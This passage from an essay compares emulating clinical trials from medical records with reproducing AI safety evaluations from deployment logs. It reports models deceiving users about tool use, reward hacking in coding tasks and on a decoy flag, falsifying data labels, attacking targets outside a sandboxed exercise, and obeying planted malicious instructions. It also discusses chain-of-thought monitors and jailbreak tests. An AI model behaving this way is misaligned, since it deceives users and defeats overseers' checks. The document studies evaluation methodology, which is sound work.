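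In *Replication of Randomized, Controlled Trials Using Real-World Data*, Thompson objects to judging records by whether they reproduce trial results. Treatments perform differently in trials and in ordinary practice, so Thompson argues that results should be expected to differ even with perfect data, and that it is wrong to discredit the records when they do. This reasonably explains the results for the slow-acting drugs, where the database correctly reflects that patients stopped early. But it makes bad emulations hard to recognise, because a confounded result can always be explained as an effect of ordinary practice. The argument is least convincing when the records show no benefit from a drug known to save lives.

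### Missing information about patients

In a University of Oxford study, *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used British general-practice records linked to hospital admissions and deaths. They chose two drugs with well-established effects: beta-blockers, which reduce deaths from heart failure, and digoxin, which does not affect them. They compared patients who started each drug with patients who did not, over two years.

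The study tried four methods of adjustment. One matched patients by propensity score, and another weighted them using the same scores. The third, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, models both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and should work if either model is right. The fourth, a deep-learning model, used each patient's whole earlier record instead of 39 chosen variables.

| Ratio for death (below 1 means fewer deaths) | Beta-blockers | Digoxin | Simulation |
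|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result, or true value in the simulation | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| No adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| Deep learning | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.64 |

No method produced estimates close to the trial results. Beta-blockers appeared useless or slightly harmful, and digoxin appeared to increase deaths. For both drugs, the weighted estimates were further from the trial results than the unadjusted ones.

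Fan and colleagues then ran a simulation to test the effect of missing information. They kept the characteristics of real patients but generated treatments and deaths from their own rules, with five chronic diseases as the confounders. With all five available, the methods came close to the true value of 0.61. Leaving out thyroid disease moved the weighting estimate to 0.70, and leaving out COPD as well moved it to 0.78. Deep learning stayed at 0.64 throughout, but it still had the full record, so it could pick up the diseases withheld from the other methods.

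Shishir Rao, a supervising author, told the University of Oxford that "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded". The study's findings make missing information the most likely explanation. The standard grade of heart failure severity was missing for more than 95% of patients, and doctors surely consider severity when they prescribe. But the simulation does not prove this explanation, because the simulated drug still looked clearly beneficial with two confounders left out, whereas the real beta-blockers did not. Either the missing information mattered more in reality than in the simulation, or something else also went wrong. One possible problem is that the study compared patients who started a drug with patients who did not. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two active drugs is usually safer, because both groups are then at a similar point in their treatment.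 RCT-DUPLICATE did this throughout and also rejected trials whose main confounders it could not measure, so its better results do not contradict the Oxford ones.

### Predicting trials before they report

An emulation is weaker evidence if the analysts already know the trial's result. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* recommends finishing the analysis before the trial reports, so that nobody can adjust it until it agrees. Forecasts of how an AI model will misbehave after release should likewise be finished before the outcome is known. Analyses finished first may agree less well with the trials. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a comparison in which 16 earlier studies of routine data, published before the corresponding trials, markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, although those studies did not set out to emulate particular trials.

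The RCT-DUPLICATE team has predicted the results of seven trials that were still running, including two of the original 32. By the FDA webinar of April 2026, six of the trials had results to compare. The slides give the figures below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trial | Trial's result | Prediction | Significance | Estimate | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) | Met | Met | Met |
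| PRONOUNCE | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | Met | Met | Met |
| SOUL | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | Borderline | Met | Met |
| SEPRA | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | 1.30 (1.16–1.44) | Missed | Met | Met |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | Met | Missed | Missed |
| GRADE | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | 1.01 (0.87–1.17) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| COBRRA-AF | Not yet reported | 0.69 (0.66–0.71) | | | |

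Four of the six predictions met the estimate and standardised difference measures, about the same proportion as among the original 32. One of the four, for the prostate cancer trial PRONOUNCE, was easy to get right. The trial stopped early with so few events that its interval runs from a 41% reduction in risk to nearly a threefold increase, so almost any sensible prediction would have fallen inside it. Another, for SOUL, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide in tablet form, was much harder. The unadjusted data gave 0.54, the adjusted prediction was 0.85, and the trial found 0.86.

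SEPRA's miss on statistical significance is also less serious than it looks, because the trial and the database study found effects in the same direction and differed only in that the database study had a narrower confidence interval. In COBRRA-VTE, a trial of anticoagulants, the team predicted the right direction but underestimated the difference between the drugs. GRADE, a diabetes trial, was the only outright failure, and the only one of the seven that the team did not class as a close emulation. According to the slides, the prediction failed because of how the outcome was measured and because doctors adjusted doses differently from the trial.

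### Benchmark, expand, calibrate

Emulating a trial whose answer is already known is useful mainly for testing whether the data and methods can be trusted with a new question. In *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) emulated a Swedish trial of removing clots from the heart's arteries after a heart attack. Like the trial, their emulation showed no difference in deaths or further heart attacks after one year. They then extended it to three years and to groups of patients that the trial had under-represented.

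*A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach* (Wang, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for cases where a company wants approval for a new use of a drug already on the market. Researchers first emulate a completed trial of the existing use. If the emulation's result is too far from the trial's, they stop and look for the reason. Otherwise they apply the same data and methods to the new use, and adjust the new result for the difference found in the first emulation.

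Suppose a trial in patients with new hips found a hazard ratio of 0.80 and its emulation gave 0.84, which is 5% too high. The researchers then study patients with new knees, for whom no trial exists, and get 0.90. Dividing by 1.05 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.86. The real procedure accounts for the precision of each study and treats the divergence as a range of possible values, so the interval around the corrected estimate is wider. Researchers can then ask how large the divergence would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

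The correction works only if the new emulation errs in the same way as the old one. The Duke-Margolis slides call this an "untestable assumption", because testing it would require the trial that the procedure is meant to replace. The assumption is fairly plausible for a move from hips to knees, but less so when the comparator changes too, since the reasons for choosing between one pair of drugs may not apply to another.

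Researchers can at least try the procedure where both trials exist, and the team has planned to do so for five pairs. For one pair, it used SUSTAIN 6, a trial of injected semaglutide, to correct the emulation of PIONEER 6, a trial of the tablets. Comparing SUSTAIN 6 with its emulation gave a scaled divergence of +0.10 when the team weighted patients by their propensity scores and −0.12 when it matched them. Both divergences are small, but they would correct the PIONEER 6 result in opposite directions. In one version, the correction adjusted for a slight overestimate of the drug's effect, although the PIONEER 6 emulation had slightly underestimated it.

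### Repeating a study in the same database

Some disagreement would remain even if the records were perfect, because researchers seldom describe their methods completely. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2022) measured this by repeating 150 published studies of routine health records with the same databases and years of data. The team followed the published methods without looking at the original results. No trial was involved, so differences between trials and ordinary care could not have caused any disagreement.

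Most reproduced results were close to the originals. In the studies that compared treatments, the median ratio of the original effect to the reproduced one was 1.0, and half of the ratios lay between 0.9 and 1.1. The correlation between original and reproduced effects was 0.85. But the ratios ranged from 0.3 to 2.1, and the reproduced estimate and its confidence interval fell on the same side of "no effect" as the originals in only 61% of cases. That measure is strict for small effects, because a minor change can move the estimate or its interval across "no effect". In 21% of the studies, the reproduced sample was less than half or more than twice the size of the original.

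The main difficulty was incomplete reporting. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues examined the descriptions of 250 studies, including the 150, and found that all but three would have forced them to make an assumption about some important part of the method. One breast cancer study reported that 97% of its patients scored zero on a modified index of other illnesses, but did not explain the modification. The team got 12% with the standard index and 74% when they left cancer out of it, guessing that the original researchers had done the same.

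Another study defined the outcome in its text by a patient's main hospital diagnosis, but the paper it cited used any diagnosis. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the reproduced one under the first definition and 1.4 times under the second, so the researchers appear not to have used either definition exactly. Only 26 of the 150 authors the team contacted clarified the method or accepted the team's assumptions. No single missing detail predicted which studies would be hard to reproduce.

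Sometimes the records had changed. One study examined deaths among people taking benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. When the team repeated it, the death rate was higher by 13 to 16 per 100 person-years, largely because the data supplier had since revised its historical files. The revised files covered the same years under the same licence, but included more patients who were older and sicker and more information about deaths. Researchers rarely report which version of a database they used, and suppliers have no common system for numbering versions.

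## What reproducing an evaluation means, and the argument from medicine

Repeating a published analysis in the same database is a different task from emulating a trial with insurance claims, and a study can pass one check and fail the other. "Reproducing" an AI evaluation can also mean different things. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and replicable when a different team gets it with materials it developed independently. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) adopted these definitions when they tried to repeat published studies of language models. They found that their work fitted neither definition, because the commercial models had changed and the original materials were incomplete.

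It is clearer to distinguish four activities by what a researcher has to run and what somebody must have kept.

### Rerun, regrading, emulation and replay

A rerun repeats the original evaluation on the same model with the same materials. To rerun the refund test, the developer would load the same version of the agent, restore the mock shop, send the 200 impostors' requests five times each and apply the same grader. This requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the test items and the grader. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) lists smaller details that a reproducible evaluation also depends on, including the rules for retrying failed requests and the software that extracts an answer from the model's text.

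Regrading means scoring stored transcripts again without rerunning the model. The developer would recount the improper payments in the 1,000 transcripts from the refund test, using the old grader or a better one. If the grader reads the chain of thought, the transcripts must include it. Regrading can reveal that the original count of 30 was wrong, but it can't show whether the agent would make 30 such payments if given the same requests again.

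Emulating an evaluation from deployment records is the counterpart of trial emulation. A researcher writes down the evaluation's design, searches stored conversations for cases that fit it, and counts what the released model did in them. The researcher doesn't have to run the model, and can use a description precise enough to recognise a matching case in place of the test items.

The main difficulty is that users' requests differ from the tester's. Let m(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves on a request of type x. The two rates are then:

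rate in the test = Σ P_test(x) · m(x)

rate in use = Σ P_use(x) · m(x)

Here P_test(x) and P_use(x) are the shares of requests of type x in the test and in ordinary use. A researcher who can estimate m(x) from the records can reweight it to match the test, but only if every type of request in the test also occurs in use. If one in 1,000 refund conversations came from an impostor as persistent as those in the test, finding 1,000 such cases would take about a million refund conversations and a way to recognise the impostors. Even closely matched requests may not reproduce the test's result. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when testers reworded multiple-choice questions, models gave more than one answer to the same question in 15% to 30% of cases.

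In replay, a model receives the opening of a stored conversation, called the prefix, and generates a new next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write X → Y for a replay in which model X responds to prefixes from model Y's conversations with users. They count each kind of misbehaviour in the new responses with a grader fixed in advance, to forecast how often X will misbehave with its own users. The old model, Y, can also respond to prefixes from its own conversations (Y → Y). The new responses should contain about as much misbehaviour as the originals, and if they don't, something about the replay differs from real use.

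| | Model | Test items | Test transcripts | User conversations | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | The original |
| Regrading | Not needed | Only if the grader uses them | Needed | Not needed | Original or new |
| Emulation | Not needed | A precise description | Not needed | Needed, with responses | One that works on users' conversations |
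| Replay | The one under study | Not needed | Not needed | Needed up to the new response | One that works on users' conversations |

Replaying an agent's work also requires the tool state, meaning the files, websites and accounts it was acting on.

### A retired model

Companies withdraw models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped accepting requests on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that found the loophole in the airline-booking test, is due to follow on 22 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 11 December 2026 as the date older versions of GPT-5 and o3 leave its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach its models.

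Academic publishing is slow compared with the pace at which models are retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model was already retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic retired it.

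Once a model is withdrawn from public use, outsiders cannot rerun a test on it, but its developer may still be able to. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It hopes to make old models available again at some point, but it has promised only to keep the weights, so Anthropic still decides whether a test can be rerun.

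Having the weights does not guarantee an exact rerun, because the original settings may no longer be available. Many published tests specify a temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. In October 2026 Anthropic removed this setting from the newest version of its API, so testers can use it only with older models, through earlier versions of the API.

Regrading and emulation are still possible after a model is retired, if someone has kept the transcripts or the conversations. Replay is also possible, but without the old weights it can only show how a newer model responds to the old model's users.

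### A private test set

OpenAI reports many of its safety results in system cards, the documents it publishes about how it tested a new model. Several of these results come from its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that resemble the hardest examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for 13 categories, such as harassment and extremism, but not the conversations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories.

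OpenAI can rerun this evaluation, but an outsider with access to the same model would have to write a new set of difficult conversations about harassment. If the outsider then measured a rate of 10% where OpenAI had reported 25%, they could not tell whether OpenAI had made a mistake or had chosen harder conversations.

OpenAI has moved towards tests that are harder for models to pass and for outsiders to repeat. It used to measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, with an adaptation of StrongReject, a published academic test. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it has replaced this with longer attacks drawn from red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

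### A changed grader

Williams and colleagues wanted to compare GPT-5's results on the Production Benchmarks with those of later models. OpenAI had changed its graders in the meantime, so they used recomputed rates for GPT-5. The table shows these beside the rates OpenAI published in November 2025. It does the same for GPT-5.1, using later figures from the GPT-5.4 system card. All figures are percentages of unsafe responses from the "Thinking" versions of the models.

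| Category | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, recomputed | GPT-5.1, published | GPT-5.1, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 18.5 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| Hate | 11.7 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 5.4 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| Sexual content | 9.4 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.7 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.5 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

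GPT-5's rate for hate did not change, but its rate for sexual content involving minors fell to a fifth of the published figure. The ranking of the two models was more stable, with GPT-5.1 doing worse than GPT-5 in all seven categories on both sets of figures, but the gap between them changed a good deal. For sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1's rate was about twice GPT-5's on the published figures and nearly ten times as high on the later ones.

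The graders may not account for all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the company changes its policies and datasets as well as its graders. OpenAI also uses the latest version of each older model in its comparisons, which may differ from the version at launch.

Williams and colleagues also do not specify whether OpenAI's recomputation scored GPT-5's old answers again or used new ones. Scoring the old answers again would be regrading, and any difference would come from the grader. Using new answers would make it a partial rerun, so chance could also contribute to the difference. If OpenAI changed the grader because it had changed its policy on harassment, then 18.5% and 24.1% may both be correct but measure different things.

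Sometimes a developer changes a grader because it was faulty. OpenAI tests whether a monitor, a second model that reads the chain of thought, can detect misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5 on two of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader that decided what counted as misbehaviour. The company plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has fixed them. With the old transcripts and a corrected grader, it could recalculate both models' scores.

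Someone who regrades an evaluation also needs to know how its developers turned verdicts into a headline result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of its own ranking of eight models, found four further results that depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait for a slow model before counting it as unavailable. These choices could change a headline result even though the models' outputs stayed the same.

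### How closely reruns agree

Attempts by outsiders to repeat published work often fail. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 appeared to come with complete materials, but the team could run only five of those. It reproduced most but not all of the results in two of the five papers, and fewer than half in the other three. In the worst case, the paper had reported that models correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages, but the team's 15 reruns gave a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%.

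These were rarely strict reruns. In four of the five, the team used a model version that differed, or might have differed, from the original, usually because the paper had not specified one. None of the papers was a developer's safety evaluation, and a developer with its own files should do better. The study is mainly evidence of how quickly materials become unusable. Missing files and outdated software were common obstacles, and retired models affected five of the 18 papers.

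Results still vary somewhat even when everything needed to rerun an evaluation is available. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts by agents and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at a temperature of zero. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, and the differences then grew.

Graders also add variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a 95-task test of agents, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. In each run, a language model wrote new marking criteria for every task, so the same performance could pass in one run and fail in another. The small number of tasks also added variation. If every task were an independent draw with the average success rate of 69.4%, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.7 points, compared with the actual 5.4.

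An overall score can stay stable across runs while a safety result varies. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, the model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 30%, 30% and 29% of cases in three runs. It obeyed malicious instructions planted by others in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases. The second measure used fewer cases, as measures of misbehaviour often do. In the refund test, with 30 improper payments in 1,000 attempts, chance alone could make a second run differ by about 1.5 percentage points, so a rerun that returned 2% or 4% would not contradict the original 3%.

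Other tests have been much steadier. *DERELAB* (2026) gave eight models 20 separately drawn sets of logic questions and found that about 95% of the variation in scores was consistent across the sets. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated two benchmarks for mental-health chatbots. CounselBench reproduced well, but results on the other changed considerably when newer models replaced the originals. A rerun can therefore succeed despite randomness, but the tester has to decide beforehand how much disagreement to expect.

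### The four-step argument

The analogy with clinical trials suggests an argument that AI evaluations are hard to check:

1. Researchers could not have emulated most clinical trials, because routine records lacked parts of the trials' design.
2. Deployment records likewise lack parts of safety evaluations.
3. What deployment records do contain is private, and companies often delete it.
4. So researchers can reproduce few safety evaluations from the records that remain.

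"Reproduce" in the conclusion has to mean "emulate", because rerunning or regrading an evaluation uses materials from the evaluation itself, which the premises do not mention. If "records" included the developer's own test files, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

The medical premise serves as a precedent and is not strictly necessary either, since the second and third premises would support the conclusion by themselves. Medical records use standard codes, and researchers have worked with them for decades, yet missing details still ruled out most of the trials in the 2019 study. Reproduction is likely to be harder in AI because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, generative models are deliberately open-ended, which makes it hard to define precisely what an evaluation should measure. Deception, for example, is harder to look up in a record than a death or a hospital admission.

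Bartlett and colleagues largely establish the first premise for their 220 trials, but its wording does not fit the 75 trials of unapproved drugs, because no records of treatment with those drugs existed. A better test would use only trials of drugs already on sale, search the free text as well as the coded fields, and count eligible patients in actual databases.

A similar count could settle the second premise. Researchers would draw a random sample of published safety evaluations and list what each required, including the model version, types of request, tools, grader and outcome. Someone with access to real stored conversations would then check whether they contain these things. Relying on a description of what such records normally contain would be quicker, but it would repeat a weakness of the medical study.

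The third premise combines two claims that need different evidence. Privacy restricts who can use the records, while deletion prevents everyone from using them, including the developer. Companies' published retention periods are some evidence about deletion, but it would be more informative to count how many of one month's conversations still existed a year later, and how many of those still had their settings, tool calls and chain of thought.

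To test the conclusion most directly, a team that had not seen the original results would try to emulate a sample of evaluations from deployment records, with measures of agreement fixed in advance, as in RCT-DUPLICATE. This would show how many evaluations could be emulated and how many emulations gave the right answer.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the 15% depends on the mix of trials. Leaving out the unapproved drugs raises it to 23%, and a different set of journals would have changed it again. Unapproved drugs also have no close equivalent in AI, because a popular model accumulates records almost immediately. Williams and colleagues had records of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from a two-week period starting a week after its release.

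A defender of the argument can drop the number and still rely on the reasons that trials could not be emulated. Even among the 72 trials of approved drugs, 48 could not be emulated, mostly because the records lacked some detail of the design. Some AI evaluations also resemble trials of unapproved drugs. For example, OpenAI tests its model for disallowed content without the additional safeguards in its products, so users never interact with the model in quite the form that the company tested. But without a number, the argument no longer supports the word "few". It shows only that some evaluations will be impossible to emulate, and the proportion is still unknown.

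A more practical objection is that reruns are cheap compared with a new trial. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $30 to $40 on 30 reruns of each of four studies, and about $450 on 15 reruns of part of the largest. Most AI evaluations also don't need human participants. According to a review cited by Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 accounted for interaction between people and the model.

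However, a rerun is easy only for someone who has the materials. For a private test of a retired model, that may be only the developer, whose claim is in doubt. The objection also doesn't change the conclusion about emulating evaluations from records, because it concerns rerunning them. An evaluation that nobody can emulate from records may still be easy to rerun, and then the incomplete records matter much less.

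With replay, a researcher can reopen a stored conversation at the same point as often as they like and have a different model respond to exactly the same words. This removes the problem that people who choose one model may differ from people who choose another. Medical researchers can't return a patient to the day of the prescription and try a different drug, so they have to find other patients who seem similar.

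But replay restores only part of the original situation. The user's later messages were replies to the old model, so they may make no sense after a new response. This may matter little in practice, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns in preliminary experiments. Replay is harder for agents, because the files and databases they worked on have usually changed, and letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Replaying ordinary conversations also provides little evidence about a planned attack that ordinary users never attempt.

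The most serious objection concerns what the records contain. Doctors see and hear things that never enter a patient's chart. In the British heart failure study, for example, the records seldom included the standard grade of severity. A language model's response, by contrast, depends only on the text and files it receives, its settings and chance. If the log contains all the text, files and settings, it includes everything about the user that could have influenced the model.

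A log may lack the developer's hidden instructions, notes the product saved from earlier conversations, or a document the user attached. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attachments because their software could not process them. Even a complete log of the model's input may not show what the evaluator needs to know, such as whether the customer asking for a refund was an impostor. Anyone who compares two models by their past conversations, without replaying them, faces the same problem as in medicine, because people may give their hardest tasks to the model they consider stronger.

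Replaying a model on its own old conversations is one way to find out how much the logs omit. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, some kinds of misbehaviour appeared at quite different rates from those in actual use. They suspect this was mainly because the replay software differed from ChatGPT's, a difference OpenAI has since corrected.

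## Which parts of a safety evaluation ordinary records contain

A log can be complete enough to replay and still be useless for emulating a particular evaluation, because the developer may have tested a model version that no customer uses or a situation that no customer has met. Bartlett and colleagues checked whether ordinary records would contain each trial's treatment, the condition being treated, the eligibility criteria and the end point. Safety evaluations have counterparts to all four, which researchers can look for in deployment records. Privacy and deletion are separate obstacles, so the easiest case to start with is a developer that searches its own records before deleting any.

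### Four tests for AI records

| In a clinical trial | In a safety evaluation | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The model and its settings | The exact version, the reasoning effort and any special configuration |
| Indication | The situation that the evaluation is about | Text or tool calls from which someone can recognise the situation |
| Eligibility criteria | The conditions for including a case | The system prompt, the available tools and which safeguards were on |
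| Primary end point | The outcome | Whatever the grader needs to decide whether the model misbehaved |

To identify what a customer used, a record must include the model's settings as well as its name. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they produce before answering and can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives the model a task requiring a web search but no working search tool. Astra failed to disclose this in 1.6% of attempts at the maximum reasoning effort, and in 2.5% to 3.3% when it had a time budget instead. OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers high-risk, which makes the model refuse more requests, so two records could list the same model name even though one customer had a much more cautious model.

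Researchers also have to find the situation in the records. A failed search is easy to find because the tool returns an error. Other situations have no distinctive wording. In OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals what the user intends, although the whole conversation can make it clear. A keyword search would miss many conversations like these, so a person or another model would have to read them in full. The impostors in the refund test would be even harder to find, since the whole conversation might not reveal them.

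The conditions include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Small changes to these instructions can matter a great deal. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Bartlett and colleagues accepted a trial if records contained 80% of its eligibility criteria. That threshold would be too lenient for an AI evaluation, which may have only three or four conditions, because changing one condition altered Astra's rate of attacks thirtyfold.

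The behaviour being evaluated determines what a record must contain to show the outcome. A grader can usually identify disallowed content from the conversation alone. To identify misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about a tool, Williams and colleagues also gave the grader the model's full chain of thought. A grader assessing an agent's work needs the whole sequence of steps, which the developer may not be able to reassemble. Some API requests to OpenAI's models have no lasting conversation identifier, so the company's monitoring system cannot join them into one sequence. If an agent's final report misdescribes something it did twenty steps earlier, the report and that step may be in separate records with nothing linking them.

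The next table applies the four tests to six common kinds of evaluation. The entries are judgements about typical designs, and individual evaluations can differ.

| Kind of evaluation | Model and settings | Situation | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Usually recorded | Common enough to find | Often differ, because safeguards are on in ordinary use | Visible in the text |
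| False claims about tool use | Usually recorded | Common enough to find | Sometimes differ | Visible if the tool calls survive |
| Reward hacking in coding | Usually recorded | Occurs, but hard to recognise | Depend on the user's files and tests | Often needs the files |
| Staged tests for deception | Usually recorded | Almost never occurs | Invented for the test | May need the chain of thought |
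| Dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber | Often a version that nobody released | Rare | Safeguards off in the test, on in use | Often needs an answer key |
| Help for novices | Usually recorded | Occurs, but expertise is unknown | No comparison group | Happens outside the conversation |

### Disallowed content and false claims about tools

Ordinary records are best suited to evaluations of disallowed content, such as harassment or instructions for violence, because users request this content without prompting from a tester and the records include the model's answers.

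OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks, its own tests for harmful content, without the safeguards in its products, which makes them harder to reproduce from deployment records. In ordinary use, a filter may stop a harmful response before the user sees it. A grader can still score that response if the company stores it with the filter's flag. If the company stores only what the user saw, the record shows that a filter intervened but not what the model had written.

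Ordinary records also make it hard to match the test's difficulty. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A stored conversation with Astra doesn't show how its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have answered, so a researcher can't tell from the record alone whether the conversation was hard enough to belong in the test.

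Records are nearly as well suited to studying false claims about tool use. Williams and colleagues describe what they call calculator hacking, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. A grader can detect this by comparing the model's answer with the stored tool call. The missing-search test works similarly, and search tools sometimes fail in real use too.

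The test conditions again differ from those in deployment. OpenAI ran this test, and another on false reports about coding work, without the standard developer prompt that all its own products include to prevent such deception. Records from those products show how the model behaves with the prompt. Companies that use the model through the API may write different instructions, so their records might come closer to the test. However, Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic and enterprise customers' conversations from their ChatGPT sample.

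### Reward hacking in coding

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended work. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. One way to measure this is to set coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any apparent success must be cheating.

Users sometimes set impossible tasks too, but unknowingly, and nothing in the record marks those tasks as impossible. A researcher who found a suspicious success would have to study the code to learn whether an honest solution had existed. Even for an ordinary task, the conversation may show that the tests passed but not what they checked.

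The files matter because a coding agent does much of its work outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues report that a typical session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things stored elsewhere. When they studied coding by OpenAI's own staff, they took about 120,000 sessions from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code, meaning the right version of the codebase and any files the programmer had not yet put under version control. OpenAI applied a similar restriction when it tested Astra on past coding tasks, using only those whose conversation and workspace it could recover.

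Both studies concerned the company's own code. An outside customer's code may be on the customer's computers, leaving the developer with only the fragments that the agent read or wrote. The chain of thought can sometimes make up for missing files, because it may include the model's plan to work around a test. OpenAI relied on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour in its internal coding traffic. But a grader who has only the chain of thought will miss any cheating that does not appear in it.

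### Staged scenarios

Evaluators often test whether a model will deceive or cheat by inventing a scenario in which misbehaviour is tempting. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic test of hacking skill in which a model proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI also planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, where taking it would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never attacked the decoy, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts.

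Ordinary users almost never create a scene like this, because it requires three unusual features at once: a nearly impossible task, a forbidden shortcut within reach, and a model that is free to use hacking tools. If each feature appeared independently in one conversation in a thousand, all three would appear together in one in a billion. They are probably not independent, since security researchers would encounter them together more often than other people, but even a rate a thousand times higher would be only one conversation in a million.

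Another of OpenAI's tests is even more artificial. An agent with a browsing task cannot reach the internet but can reach a simulated message board, where existing messages urge it to act improperly. The designers repeatedly revised the scenario to make misbehaviour more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages in 52% of attempts and Astra in none. A search of customer records would probably find no cases like this, so it could not show whether either result was correct.

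Evaluators can also repeat a scenario as often as they like. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a researcher would need about 1,800 comparable conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do to the prompt, and Astra falsified nothing. So even 1,800 real conversations would be of little use if the users had explained why accuracy mattered.

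Records can still help evaluators decide which situations to stage. OpenAI developed the decoy test after earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That incident also centered on hard ExploitGym problems. One case is enough to justify a new test, but evaluators can't calculate a rate from it to compare with the test's result.

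### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability test measures the most a model can do, for example in biology or hacking. Ordinary records show only what it did after refusals and filters took effect, which can be far less.

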